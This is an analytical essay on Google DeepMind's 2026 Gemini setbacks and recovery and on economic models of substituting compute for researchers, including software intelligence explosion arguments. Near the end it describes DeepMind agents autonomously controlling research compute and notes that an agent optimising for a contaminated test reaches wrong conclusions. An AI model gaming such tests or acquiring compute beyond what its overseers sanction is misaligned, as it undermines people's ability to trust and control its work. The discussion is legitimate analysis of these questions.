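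Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, two years and seven months after the merger. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, later said that Google had the smartest model in the world "for a brief moment". Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, as Google's managers had done after ChatGPT came out.

The climb fits all three explanations. By Epoch's central estimates, DeepMind began 2025 with slightly more compute than any other laboratory. It had also rehired one of the most experienced researchers in the field and replaced two programmes with one. Google made these changes so close together that nobody can tell from the outcome which mattered most.

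### Gemini 3.5 Pro

Anthropic and OpenAI soon released better models. *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that in April 2026, as Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, Brin told hundreds of employees that DeepMind had to move faster. The article is a Reuters report that draws on seven people who knew about Gemini's development. Brin has also urged key staff to go "all in" on Gemini.

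In May, Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July. In the Fortune article *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) counts three missed deadlines in all. Two sources told Reuters that Google delayed the model after internal tests showed it still trailed rivals in areas such as coding.

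Google continued to release models from its lighter Flash class. In August, Hill-Smith said that the best of them, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories, which would put Google sixth or seventh. In the SemiAnalysis article of 7 August that declared Gemini "cooked", Kan and colleagues put Google eighth or ninth, "depending on how you count". Both rankings compared a small Google model with some much larger rival models, so they reflected Google's lack of a new flagship as well as the quality of its research.

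The same article says Google had "silently canceled" Gemini 3.5 Pro. Three days later a Google spokesperson told Nolan the model was still in testing. Google had released no model above the Flash class by late September, when Gemini 4 came out.

SemiAnalysis also cites slower growth in the use of Gemini as a sign of decline. Traffic through Google's own developer interface rose by 60% in the first quarter of 2026, from 10 billion to 16 billion tokens per minute, but by only 38% in the second, to 22 billion. However, the increase was 6 billion in both quarters, so growth had stopped accelerating but developers weren't abandoning Gemini.

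### The departures and the new leadership

In one week in June, Shazeer left for OpenAI and John Jumper left for Anthropic. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic.

On 5 August, Alphabet announced that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, with few people reporting to him. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over running the laboratory day to day. His title is senior vice president, not chief executive, and he works in California. Dean and Vinyals left the same day to found the start-up Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le, two other senior Google engineers. All three people who had led Gemini to first place had now left, less than nine months after Gemini 3 came out.

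Cai reports in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* that Google has invested in Discovery Loop and will supply it with computing capacity. So the founders still have access to Google's chips, now as customers with their own research programme.

Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that the reorganisation moved power from London to Google's headquarters and made the laboratory less independent. Google denied this and said that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. But two of Reuters' sources said that on 6 August managers told staff that some teams would move out of DeepMind into Google proper.

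It is unclear how far the delays caused the reshuffle. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, Google said that Hassabis's move and Dean's departure were unconnected, and it didn't attribute the change of leadership to late models. Hassabis said that artificial general intelligence was close and he wanted time to think about it. But in a memo that day Pichai called for faster work, and a source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had already been more formally involved in recent releases than Hassabis.

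Outsiders mostly took the news as a sign of decline, and Alphabet's shares fell by 4%. Kan and colleagues made the boldest forecast, writing that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and that its odds of reaching the state of the art again "have dropped to zero". They considered whether new leaders might do better with a clean slate, but dismissed the idea because they saw Google's slow and timid culture as the real problem.

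### The return with Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 4 Argon to selected users on 30 September, eight weeks after the reshuffle. Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon followed within seven weeks. The main independent results come from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) and the firm's earlier articles. Its model page, *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, gives Argon's exact place at launch.

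| Date in 2026 | Model | Test | Score | Place | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Argon | Intelligence Index, version 4.3 | 53 | Eighth of 223 models in its price class | GPT-6 Astra, 53 |
| Late October | Argon | Intelligence Index, version 5 | 50 | Sixth | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| 28 October | Carbon | Intelligence Index, version 5 | 59 | First | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| 28 October | Carbon | Coding Agent Index | 59 | Second | Claude Opus 5.5, 62 |
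| 18 November | Neon | Intelligence Index, version 5 | 61 | Third | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 |
| 18 November | Neon | Coding Agent Index, updated tests | 59 | Level with the best | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 58 each |

Argon scored 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above the Flash class. The firm again counted Google among the top three laboratories. Argon could still rank only eighth among models because rival laboratories each had several strong ones.

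Carbon's first place warrants some caution because Artificial Analysis had changed its method the day before. *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, an article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, points out that the new version uses many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, which suit expensive American models. But the change doesn't seem to have favoured Google over its American rivals, since Argon was level with GPT-6 Astra on the old version and seven points behind it on the new one.

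Carbon briefly led the index, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, but by 17 November both Anthropic and OpenAI had better models on it. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* explains that Google first offered Carbon to people defending computer systems against attack. Neon, which anyone could use from its launch, did well in other rankings too. *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model* (Copes, 2026) reports that it came second on SimpleBench. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* cites second place on the Vals Index and claims first place on the Coding Agent Index, where Artificial Analysis describes Neon as in line with the best Claude models.

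This evidence puts Google in the leading group, some way behind the leader. It also refutes SemiAnalysis's forecast, unless "state of the art" means a longer lead or a lead on every test. Kan and colleagues gave Google no chance of returning to the top, but 82 days later it had the highest-scoring model on the index they had used to show how far it had fallen.

### Explanations of the slip and Google's replies

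People inside and outside Google have offered several reasons for the slip. Nolan spoke to three DeepMind engineers and one former employee, none of whom she names.

| Explanation | Who gives it | Google's position |
|---|---|---|
| Google sold its compute to rivals or allocated it badly | Kan and colleagues | Its cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, has called selling to competitors a natural consequence of being a "platform company" |
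| Too many good researchers left | Kan and colleagues | People regularly move between technology companies |
| The laboratory gave coding priority too late | The engineers who spoke to Nolan | It needed to improve in coding and agents, and its teams were working on it |
| Staff were exhausted | The employees who spoke to Nolan | The field is intensely competitive, and researchers have publicly said they are excited about their work |
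| Hassabis was rarely seen by the Gemini team | One engineer and the former employee who spoke to Nolan | He was often in the London office and made regular visits to California |

If a supposed cause of Google's slip was still present when Google recovered, that cause probably wasn't decisive.

### Chips for competitors

Google Cloud already rents hundreds of thousands of TPUs to Anthropic. Kan and colleagues estimate that Google will also sell Anthropic more than 20% of all the TPUs it ships between July 2026 and the end of 2027, and that it has promised to rent many hundreds of thousands more to Anthropic and Meta. They say Meta and SpaceX also make money from spare chips but, unlike Google, keep the option of taking them back for their own researchers. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed version of these estimates and advertises it throughout the article, but Epoch AI also lists Google as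 one of Anthropic's two main suppliers.

Most of these deals came too late to cause the slip. Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, so the chips it shipped from July onwards couldn't have helped train the model on time. Only the chips that Anthropic was already renting could have contributed to the delay.

At the end of 2025, by Epoch's central estimates, DeepMind had 1.3 times as much compute as Anthropic. With the elasticity of 0.7 implied by Sholto Douglas's guess, DeepMind should have progressed about 1.2 times as fast. Instead it fell behind. Its share of Google's chips may have shrunk in early 2026, but it would have had to shrink enormously. SemiAnalysis reports industry talk that Gemini 3.5 Pro was roughly as good as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, the same month as Gemini 3. If that is right, DeepMind had made little progress in more than half a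 year. To slow to even a quarter of its former speed, it would have had to lose 86% of its compute:

1 − 0.25^(1/0.7) ≈ 0.86

Nobody has reported a cut of that size, so a shortage of chips was at most a small part of the problem.

Selling compute to Anthropic may have hurt Google's position more by speeding up a competitor than by slowing DeepMind. If Google had instead given DeepMind 500,000 of the H100-equivalents that Anthropic was renting (an invented number), then at the same elasticity DeepMind would have been 21% faster and gained a little over a month in half a year. Anthropic's compute would have fallen from 1.19 million to 0.69 million H100-equivalents, making it 32% slower and losing it almost two months. But Anthropic would surely have looked for chips elsewhere, and its investor Amazon would have been glad to help.

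The sales bring in money that Google can spend on more chips, so whether they harm DeepMind depends on how quickly Google can turn that money back into compute. SemiAnalysis expects the cloud business to be making $120 billion a year from TPU sales by the end of 2027, and estimates Gemini's annual revenue in mid-2026 at $12 billion. But new data centres take years to build, and Google seems to be short of capacity in the meantime. It agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $11 billion a year, almost as much as Gemini's estimated revenue. That is about $11 per chip-hour, a high price even if each chip does the work of two or three H100s. Google may need these chips for cloud customers rather than for DeepMind.

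Gemini recovered while Google's deals with Anthropic were still in force, so the deals are a poor explanation of what went wrong in the spring. They could still do harm, since most of the chips have yet to ship.

SemiAnalysis sees the sales as a symptom of a deeper lack of conviction, and thinks Google's managers had decided that cloud profits were worth giving up the frontier for. This is hard to reconcile with Gemini 4, or with Alphabet's decision in July to raise its planned capital spending for 2026 from $190 billion to about $205 billion, which Business Standard reported in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. The spending is the weaker evidence, because much of it pays for data centres that serve cloud customers. The more modest claim that the cloud business wins too many disputes over chips could still be true.

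### The researchers who left

SemiAnalysis told clients months before August that DeepMind was losing large numbers of people from its reinforcement-learning teams. These losses could have done real damage, because Gemini was weakest at coding and long tasks, for which laboratories rely on reinforcement learning. The published part of the article names a few famous people who left, but gives no number or dates for the others.

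The best-known departures came too late to have caused the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro. Shazeer and Jumper left in June, when Google was supposed to release the model, and Dean and Vinyals left after Google had missed at least two release dates. DeepMind employees told Nolan that frustration at being behind was one reason people were leaving, so the delay probably caused some of the departures. Others wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. That reason has little to do with conditions at DeepMind, and Google tried to counter it with large retention bonuses.

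In April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose, and more than 580 employees signed a letter of protest. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned over the deal in June. Anthropic had refused similar terms, so the contract might help explain why some researchers went there, but not why others moved to OpenAI, which had signed a similar deal.

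Gemini 4's success is poor evidence about what Google lost when Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals left, because their contribution to it is unknown. Twelve weeks after Dean left, Carbon came first. But Google said before the end of August that it had already begun training Gemini 4, and much of the preparation must have come earlier. The three may have contributed a great deal to the models that appeared after they left.

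### Coding, overwork and absent leaders

An engineer at DeepMind told Nolan that many of the mistakes began in the summer of 2025. The engineer said Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, and gave too little priority to Gemini's coding abilities. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI built coding agents, which write and test software over many steps, and then turned the same technology into products for other office work. The engineer said that "by the time you realize something like that", months have passed and "it also becomes political".

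The neglect of coding is the best-supported explanation for the delays. Three engineers blamed it, two of Reuters' sources said weak coding results had held up the release, and Google admitted that it had to improve. Hill-Smith's independent tests also showed Gemini far behind on coding agents.

The recovery also fits a change of priorities, because Gemini improved most where it had been weakest. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests how well a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer, Artificial Analysis gave Argon 57% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 4%. On a test of factual knowledge, however, Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly, five percentage points fewer than the older model. More chips or better researchers alone might have been expected to raise both scores, so they explain the uneven result less easily. Argon also guessed less often when it didn't know the answer,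 though, which can lower the number of correct answers.

In July 2025 Google made a deal with Windsurf, a company that makes coding tools, to help build its own coding platform, so its managers saw that the market existed. They may have treated coding as a product to build when they also needed to train a different kind of model. That mistake would be partly one of research judgement and partly organisational, since the people who chose Gemini's goals also had a search business to defend.

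Overwork explains less of why Google fell behind. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said that constant crunch leads to burnout. Tired people make mistakes, but that would explain Google's lag only if its staff were more exhausted than those at OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody has compared them. Google then released four models in seven weeks, so there is little sign that the pressure had eased. Exhaustion may have more effect on how many people leave in the next year.

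The complaint about leadership also has a weakness, because an energetic founder can speed up a plan without noticing that something is missing from it. The engineer who had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area praised Brin for being "incredibly hands-on". But Brin had been back since 2023 and was already urging people to work harder in early 2025, before Google neglected coding.

### Bets from the spring

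On 30 November the Financial Times published an interview with Kavukcuoglu about Gemini 4. According to Xataka, a Spanish technology site, he said the improvements came largely from investments and bets DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier, which had produced results gradually, with no big, sudden change. According to Mint, he also credited AI systems that help develop their successors, but he didn't explain how DeepMind uses them.

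Counting back six or seven months gives roughly May, two to three months before the reshuffle. This is plausible given how long models take to train. Epoch AI estimates that the final run of GPT-4.5 alone took at least 90 days, whereas Argon appeared 56 days after Kavukcuoglu took over. DeepMind also could not have trained four large models from scratch one after another in seven weeks, so the models must have shared earlier work or been trained at the same time.

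Kavukcuoglu has a stake in this account, because he was chief technology officer in the spring and presumably helped choose the bets. But it also credits Hassabis, Dean and Vinyals, and perhaps Shazeer, whereas a new leader who wanted to look like a rescuer would have told a different story.

If he is right, the reshuffle didn't start the recovery, but it could have helped the later models. Neon came out 15 weeks after the change, which is long enough for new leaders to move chips and people into post-training. The timing also doesn't rule out an earlier organisational change as a cause. Brin had told employees in April to move faster, and DeepMind made the bets around then or shortly afterwards.

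Kavukcuoglu's account is less useful for choosing among the three explanations, because the published reports don't say what the bets were. If DeepMind gave Gemini a much larger share of its chips in the spring, compute may have been the problem after all. If it adopted a new method of training models to write code, that would point to research skill. If the leaders closed competing projects and put everyone on Gemini, the cause was organisational. One engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to poor results with a big reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities", which would combine at least two of these explanations.

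DeepMind developed Gemini 3.5 Pro and much of Gemini 4 within months of each other, under the same leaders. Google dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro, while Gemini 4 reached the top of an index. Unless DeepMind's compute changed a lot in the spring, the results probably differed because of what its leaders had asked people to work on.

If new bets keep taking six or seven months to produce results, the first models that DeepMind plans and trains without Dean and Vinyals should appear around February or March 2027. By then Anthropic will have received some of the TPUs that Google is selling it, and Shazeer will have been at OpenAI for more than half a year. SemiAnalysis was wrong about 2026, but those months will be a fairer test of its concerns about losing researchers and selling chips to rivals.

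## How far researchers and compute can replace each other

DeepMind's history can't show what more chips alone, or more researchers alone, would have achieved. Economists approach this question with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the quantities of inputs. Here the inputs are research compute and researchers' work, and the output is research effort, which determines how fast a laboratory's algorithms improve.

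### A formula for two inputs

The usual formula has a constant elasticity of substitution:

output = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

K is research compute, L is researchers' labour, and a is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes the weighted average, and reverses the power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how well a surplus of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. If σ is very large, ρ is close to 1 and the output is close to a simple weighted average, so chips and researchers replace each other freely. If σ is close to 0, the scarcer input limits the output, as when a bus company has more buses than drivers. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a).

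Take a laboratory with one unit of each input and equal weights, so that its output is 1. It gets ten times the compute and keeps the same staff. With an elasticity of 2.58, its output becomes

[½ × 10^0.61 + ½]^(1/0.61) ≈ 4.6

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the compute | With 1,000 times | With unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
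| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Because the weights are equal, the same numbers apply to a laboratory that increases its staff tenfold and keeps the same chips. If both inputs grow tenfold, output grows tenfold whatever the elasticity.

This elasticity is a different quantity from the 0.7 implied by Sholto Douglas's guess about Gemini. His figure describes how much faster the work goes with more compute, not whether more staff could have had the same effect. Ten times the compute makes research five times as fast if σ is 1 and compute has a weight of 0.7, but also if σ is 0.5 and the weight is 0.89. Both cases fit his guess, but in the second no amount of compute could make the programme more than nine times as fast.

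σ matters most to a laboratory that has much more of one input than the other. Suppose a company has ten units of compute and one unit of labour. If σ is 2.58, doubling its compute raises output by 78%, while doubling its labour raises output by only 17%. If σ is 0.1, doubling compute adds almost nothing, and doubling labour doubles output. Managers who agree on how many chips and researchers Google has could therefore still disagree about which to add next, because they have different estimates of σ.

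### What laboratories' purchases suggest

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they describe as a first estimate of σ for frontier laboratories. They had no direct measure of research output, so they looked at what the laboratories bought. If wages rise compared with the price of compute, a firm that can easily replace people with chips will move much of its spending to chips. For a firm that keeps its costs as low as possible, the formula implies

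ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. If labour becomes ten times as expensive relative to compute, a firm with σ = 1 will use ten times as much compute per employee. With σ = 2.58 it will use 380 times as much, and with σ = 0.1 only about 1.3 times as much.

Whitfill and Wu's data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one firm in one year, although the periods they list add up to 25. The best wage data come from DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, when it was a non-profit. For the rest, they relied on job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, and chip prices from Epoch AI's data on rental rates.

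With compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. When the input is instead the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the laboratory can also run more near-frontier experiments.

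The same purchases can produce both results. Suppose that over some years wages double, the price of a computing operation falls to a tenth, and the frontier training run grows 1,000-fold (the numbers are invented). The laboratory buys 1,000 times as much research compute and hires five times as many people.

Labour has become 20 times as expensive relative to compute, measured in operations, and each employee has 200 times as much compute. This implies an elasticity of substitution of ln 200 / ln 20, or about 1.8.

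The result reverses if compute is measured in near-frontier experiments instead of operations. Such an experiment costs 100 times as much as before, because it needs 1,000 times the operations at a tenth of the price. Labour has therefore become 50 times cheaper relative to experiments. The laboratory can run as many of these experiments as before, but it has five times the staff, so the number per employee has fallen to a fifth. This implies an elasticity of ln 5 / ln 50, or about 0.4. Which elasticity applies depends on whether researchers learn from operations or from experiments close to the size of the final model.

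Some simple checks also changed the estimates:

| Version | Compute as the input | Near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All four firms | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Different calculation of chip prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe all the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which would make compute and researchers complements even in the first model. The finding that they are substitutes depends partly on the method used to calculate chip costs. The estimate near zero is more stable but not very precise. With the larger of the paper's two error margins, its 95% range would extend to about 0.7.

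DeepMind's own figures, where the wage data are best, leave the same contradiction. Better wage data from the other laboratories probably wouldn't resolve it.

### What the estimates leave out

The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every firm in every year. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. The two sources may differ partly because they count different things as training.

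If the ratio were wrong by the same factor throughout, the error would change only the constant in the equation and would do no harm. But the ratio probably changed as DeepMind went from programs that played Atari games to Gemini. The fixed ratio also implies that every laboratory can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge could make their second estimate badly wrong. The second calculation in effect tests only whether headcount followed relative prices after adjusting for the size of training runs.

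PitchBook's headcounts don't separate researchers from sales or product staff, so the estimates are reliable only if researchers' share of staff stayed constant. At OpenAI that share fell soon after the data end, because the research staff grew much more slowly than the rest of the company.

The method also assumes that a laboratory can adjust how many chips it uses in response to this year's prices. Sundar Pichai described a slower process in an interview reported in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, saying that "the compute we have today is a function of decisions I made in 2024" and that everyone in the industry wishes they had twice what they had planned for. A laboratory can hire people while it waits for chips, and its spending then reflects the delay as well as any judgement about how well researchers and compute can replace each other.

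The model does not include differences in skill. Every employee is the same unit of labour, so a laboratory that pays more for better researchers appears to pay more for the same labour. Meta's recruitment of experienced people from OpenAI in 2025 would therefore show up mainly as a sharp rise in wages.

The estimate also leaves out organisation, which is a more serious omission when comparing the three explanations. It assumes that laboratories choose the cheapest combination of chips and people for the research they want. If internal politics determined how much compute each researcher had, the data reflect those politics rather than how well compute and researchers can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu allow for lasting differences in productivity between firms, but not for changes within one firm, such as Google's merger of its two laboratories in 2023.

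Their results therefore do little to explain why DeepMind fell behind, but they show that the answer depends on how large an experiment must be before its result holds for the final AI model. The second model includes a factor, x, for researchers' ability to extrapolate from smaller tests. If researchers can learn what they need from tests a thousandth of the frontier's size, x is 1,000, and a laboratory with 100,000 H100s can test ideas with runs about as large as GPT-3's.

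Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, but a team with better judgement could have a higher x than its rivals and so learn more from the same chips. Yi Tay's short tests at Reka were an attempt at this. Skill can therefore replace compute even if extra people of ordinary skill can't, but only up to a point, because some improvements show their value only in large models.

### Davidson's case against a hard limit

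The same elasticity matters for whether AI systems that do AI research could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which they improve their own algorithms faster and faster without any new hardware. This is a useful extreme case of substituting researchers for chips, because the supply of researchers becomes practically unlimited while the supply of chips stays fixed.

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note, examines how far researchers can replace compute. It starts with an argument from Epoch AI. Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at about 0.7. If AI research is similar, even an unlimited number of researchers could make it only about five times as fast without more compute (Davidson gets six because he rounds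 ρ, the substitution parameter calculated from the elasticity). Other estimates from the wider economy imply limits between 2 and about 100 times.

Davidson thinks these figures are a poor guide to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude, a range over which nobody has tested the formula. The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually find production methods that suit the inputs they have. Pichai made a similar point about Google, saying that limits on compute inspire creativity and help researchers find more efficient algorithms. He has an obvious reason to say this, since his company rations its researchers' chips.

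Another objection is that manufacturing data show what happens when a firm adds workers, not what happens when its workers become smarter or think faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times as fast. At an elasticity of 0.7, an unlimited number of median researchers would make it only five times as fast. Unless the guess is too high, a few excellent researchers can do things that any number of median ones can't, and a formula based only on the number of researchers leaves this out. But the guess came from only eight people, who work in a field that rewards talent very generously and may overrate it.

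Davidson also argues that the input to consider is experiments rather than compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. By improving algorithms, AI researchers would therefore increase the number of experiments as well as the amount of thinking.

One objection is that better algorithms also improve the largest model. If they double what every run achieves, an experiment near that model's level takes as large a share of the cluster as before. Whitfill and Wu make this point about their own model, in which algorithmic progress leaves the number of near-frontier experiments unchanged.

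Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller runs, which would mean x can keep rising. He also thinks the reply implies that algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments, yet he sees no sign of a slowdown.

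The record of the past ten years is less decisive than it looks. A few companies now own or rent most AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that all the world's chips could run may have fallen while the number at the leading laboratories held steady. The measured progress may also be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of it to improvements whose benefit grows with model size. These produce larger gains every time a laboratory scales up, even if its researchers discover nothing new that year.

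Davidson also finds it hard to believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't make progress more than ten times as fast. They could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and improve every piece of software. They would need only one successful method, so limited compute could stop them only by blocking every method. He accepts that a sceptic can reply that the maximum speed is low, and nobody has evidence from such an extreme situation.

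Overall, he thinks σ probably lies between 0.83 and 1. He says the difference within this range matters little until the supply of researchers has grown enormously, but the formula suggests it matters sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, research is 32 times as fast if σ is 1 and only about 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83.

He tentatively estimates a 10 to 40% chance of an explosion that would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. He considers a slower outcome more likely, so he doesn't dismiss compute as a limit.

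Whether progress feeds on itself also depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms of quality A improve at a rate proportional to

A^φ × (research effort)^λ

If the exponent φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last, and if the exponent λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. Suppose φ is 0.4, λ is 0.8 and the weights are equal. If σ is above 1, explosive growth requires φ + λ to be greater than 1. The sum here is 1.2, so better algorithms make it possible to run more AI researchers, who improve the algorithms faster each time. If σ is 1, only half of λ counts, so the sum is 0.8 and growth isn't explosive. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, and growth can't be explosive unless φ alone is above 1. But if φ were that high, human researchers could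 have caused explosive growth without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

### DeepMind's research agents

A supply of AI systems that can do research is no longer purely hypothetical. The mathematician Hannah Fry interviewed Koray Kavukcuoglu on DeepMind's podcast about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems, in an episode listed under 19 November 2026 (moon.fm, 2026).

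According to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026), agents now control part of the compute that DeepMind sets aside for Gemini and use it to run experiments on their own. In some parts of the research process, models test hypotheses, build and train small test models, and evaluate the results. DeepMind intends to increase the agents' share. Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026) adds that the agents choose which experiments to run and manage the budgets for them, but that DeepMind hasn't said how much compute they have or which experiments they control.

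The statement is hard to assess without knowing what share of the research compute the agents use. With 1% they would be a trial, while with half they would be doing a large part of the laboratory's experimental work. Kavukcuoglu credits self-improvement with part of Gemini 4's progress, but, as unwire.hk points out in *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026), his Financial Times interview gave no figure for the size of the effect. DeepMind's bets from the spring could account for the same improvement.

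An older example with measured results is AlphaEvolve, a Gemini-based agent that searches for better algorithms, which DeepMind presented in 2025. It made one important component of Gemini 23% faster, as Xataka notes, and this cut the model's training time by 1%. These figures would be consistent with the component having taken up about a twentieth of the training time. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 1% saving is equivalent to about 1,000 chips. This is useful and cheap, but a laboratory would need many more such improvements to produce a better model than its rivals'.

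### Measures from other laboratories

Anthropic says that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company adds to its software. In September 2026 Anthropic also reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and they don't show how important the work led by Claude was.

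OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced the same month that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

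Both companies are measuring how much work AI does, and a figure like "80% of the code" can suggest a much larger gain in research than the laboratory gets. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI makes this part ten times as fast. A project that took 100 days now takes 64, so the staff get 1.56 times as much done. Even if code took no time, the figure would only rise to 1.67. The laboratory's compute hasn't changed, so in the formula with equal weights, the 1.56 figure raises research output by 27% if σ is 2.58, by 25% if it is 1, and by 8% if it is 0.1.

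In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues independently tested AI agents as researchers. In two case studies, they gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but the judges knew the problems well and had no AI product to sell.

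Dwarkesh Patel reports a similar division in *Eric Jang*, from the Dwarkesh Podcast. Jang, a former DeepMind robotics researcher, rebuilt the Go program AlphaGo with modern AI tools and had AI models work on the project in an automated research loop. The models were already fairly good at writing and running experiments and at tuning settings, but they struggled to choose the next question and to abandon unproductive approaches.

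This suggests that AI is first relieving the shortage of people who can build and run things. Research judgement, which was already the more lasting advantage, seems harder to automate.

### Researchers made of compute

An AI researcher also needs chips to run on. Whitfill and Wu express this by adding the AI researchers to the human ones:

L = H + A × K_inf / c

H is the human staff, K_inf is the compute available for running AI researchers, A is the quality of the algorithms, and c is the compute one AI researcher would need if A were 1. A chip that is running an AI researcher cannot be used for experiments.

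Suppose AI systems could do everything a human researcher does, and the laboratory ran so many that its human staff hardly affected the total. With equal weights and an elasticity of 1, the laboratory would do best to split its chips equally between AI researchers and experiments. Ten times the chips would then give it ten times the researchers and experiments, and so ten times the output. With a fixed human staff, the same increase in chips would multiply output by only 3.2. At an elasticity of 0.1, it would multiply output by 10 with AI researchers and by only 1.08 with a fixed human staff.

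Completely automating AI research would end the shortage of researchers and make compute more valuable. A company with as many chips as Google would gain the most, if it let its laboratory use them. Pichai says Google's cloud business already gives up short-term revenue so that frontier research has enough compute, though he didn't say how much.

In 2026 laboratories are still far from complete automation. Pichai told Big Technology that "we are pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement, and that agents work alongside researchers in various parts of model development. As long as people remain necessary, the best researchers at a laboratory with many agents may spend their days deciding which of the agents' results to believe.

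Judging an agent's results is hard. If an agent tries 1,000 changes that have no real effect, and random variation between runs is typically 0.2%, the best of them will look about 0.65% better than the original. Repeating the winning run would expose the mistake, which takes little compute for a small model but a great deal for one near the frontier. Somebody also has to choose what the agent tries to improve. If the training data contains test questions, an agent that optimises for the test will reach the wrong conclusion sooner than a person would.

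### The decisions people keep

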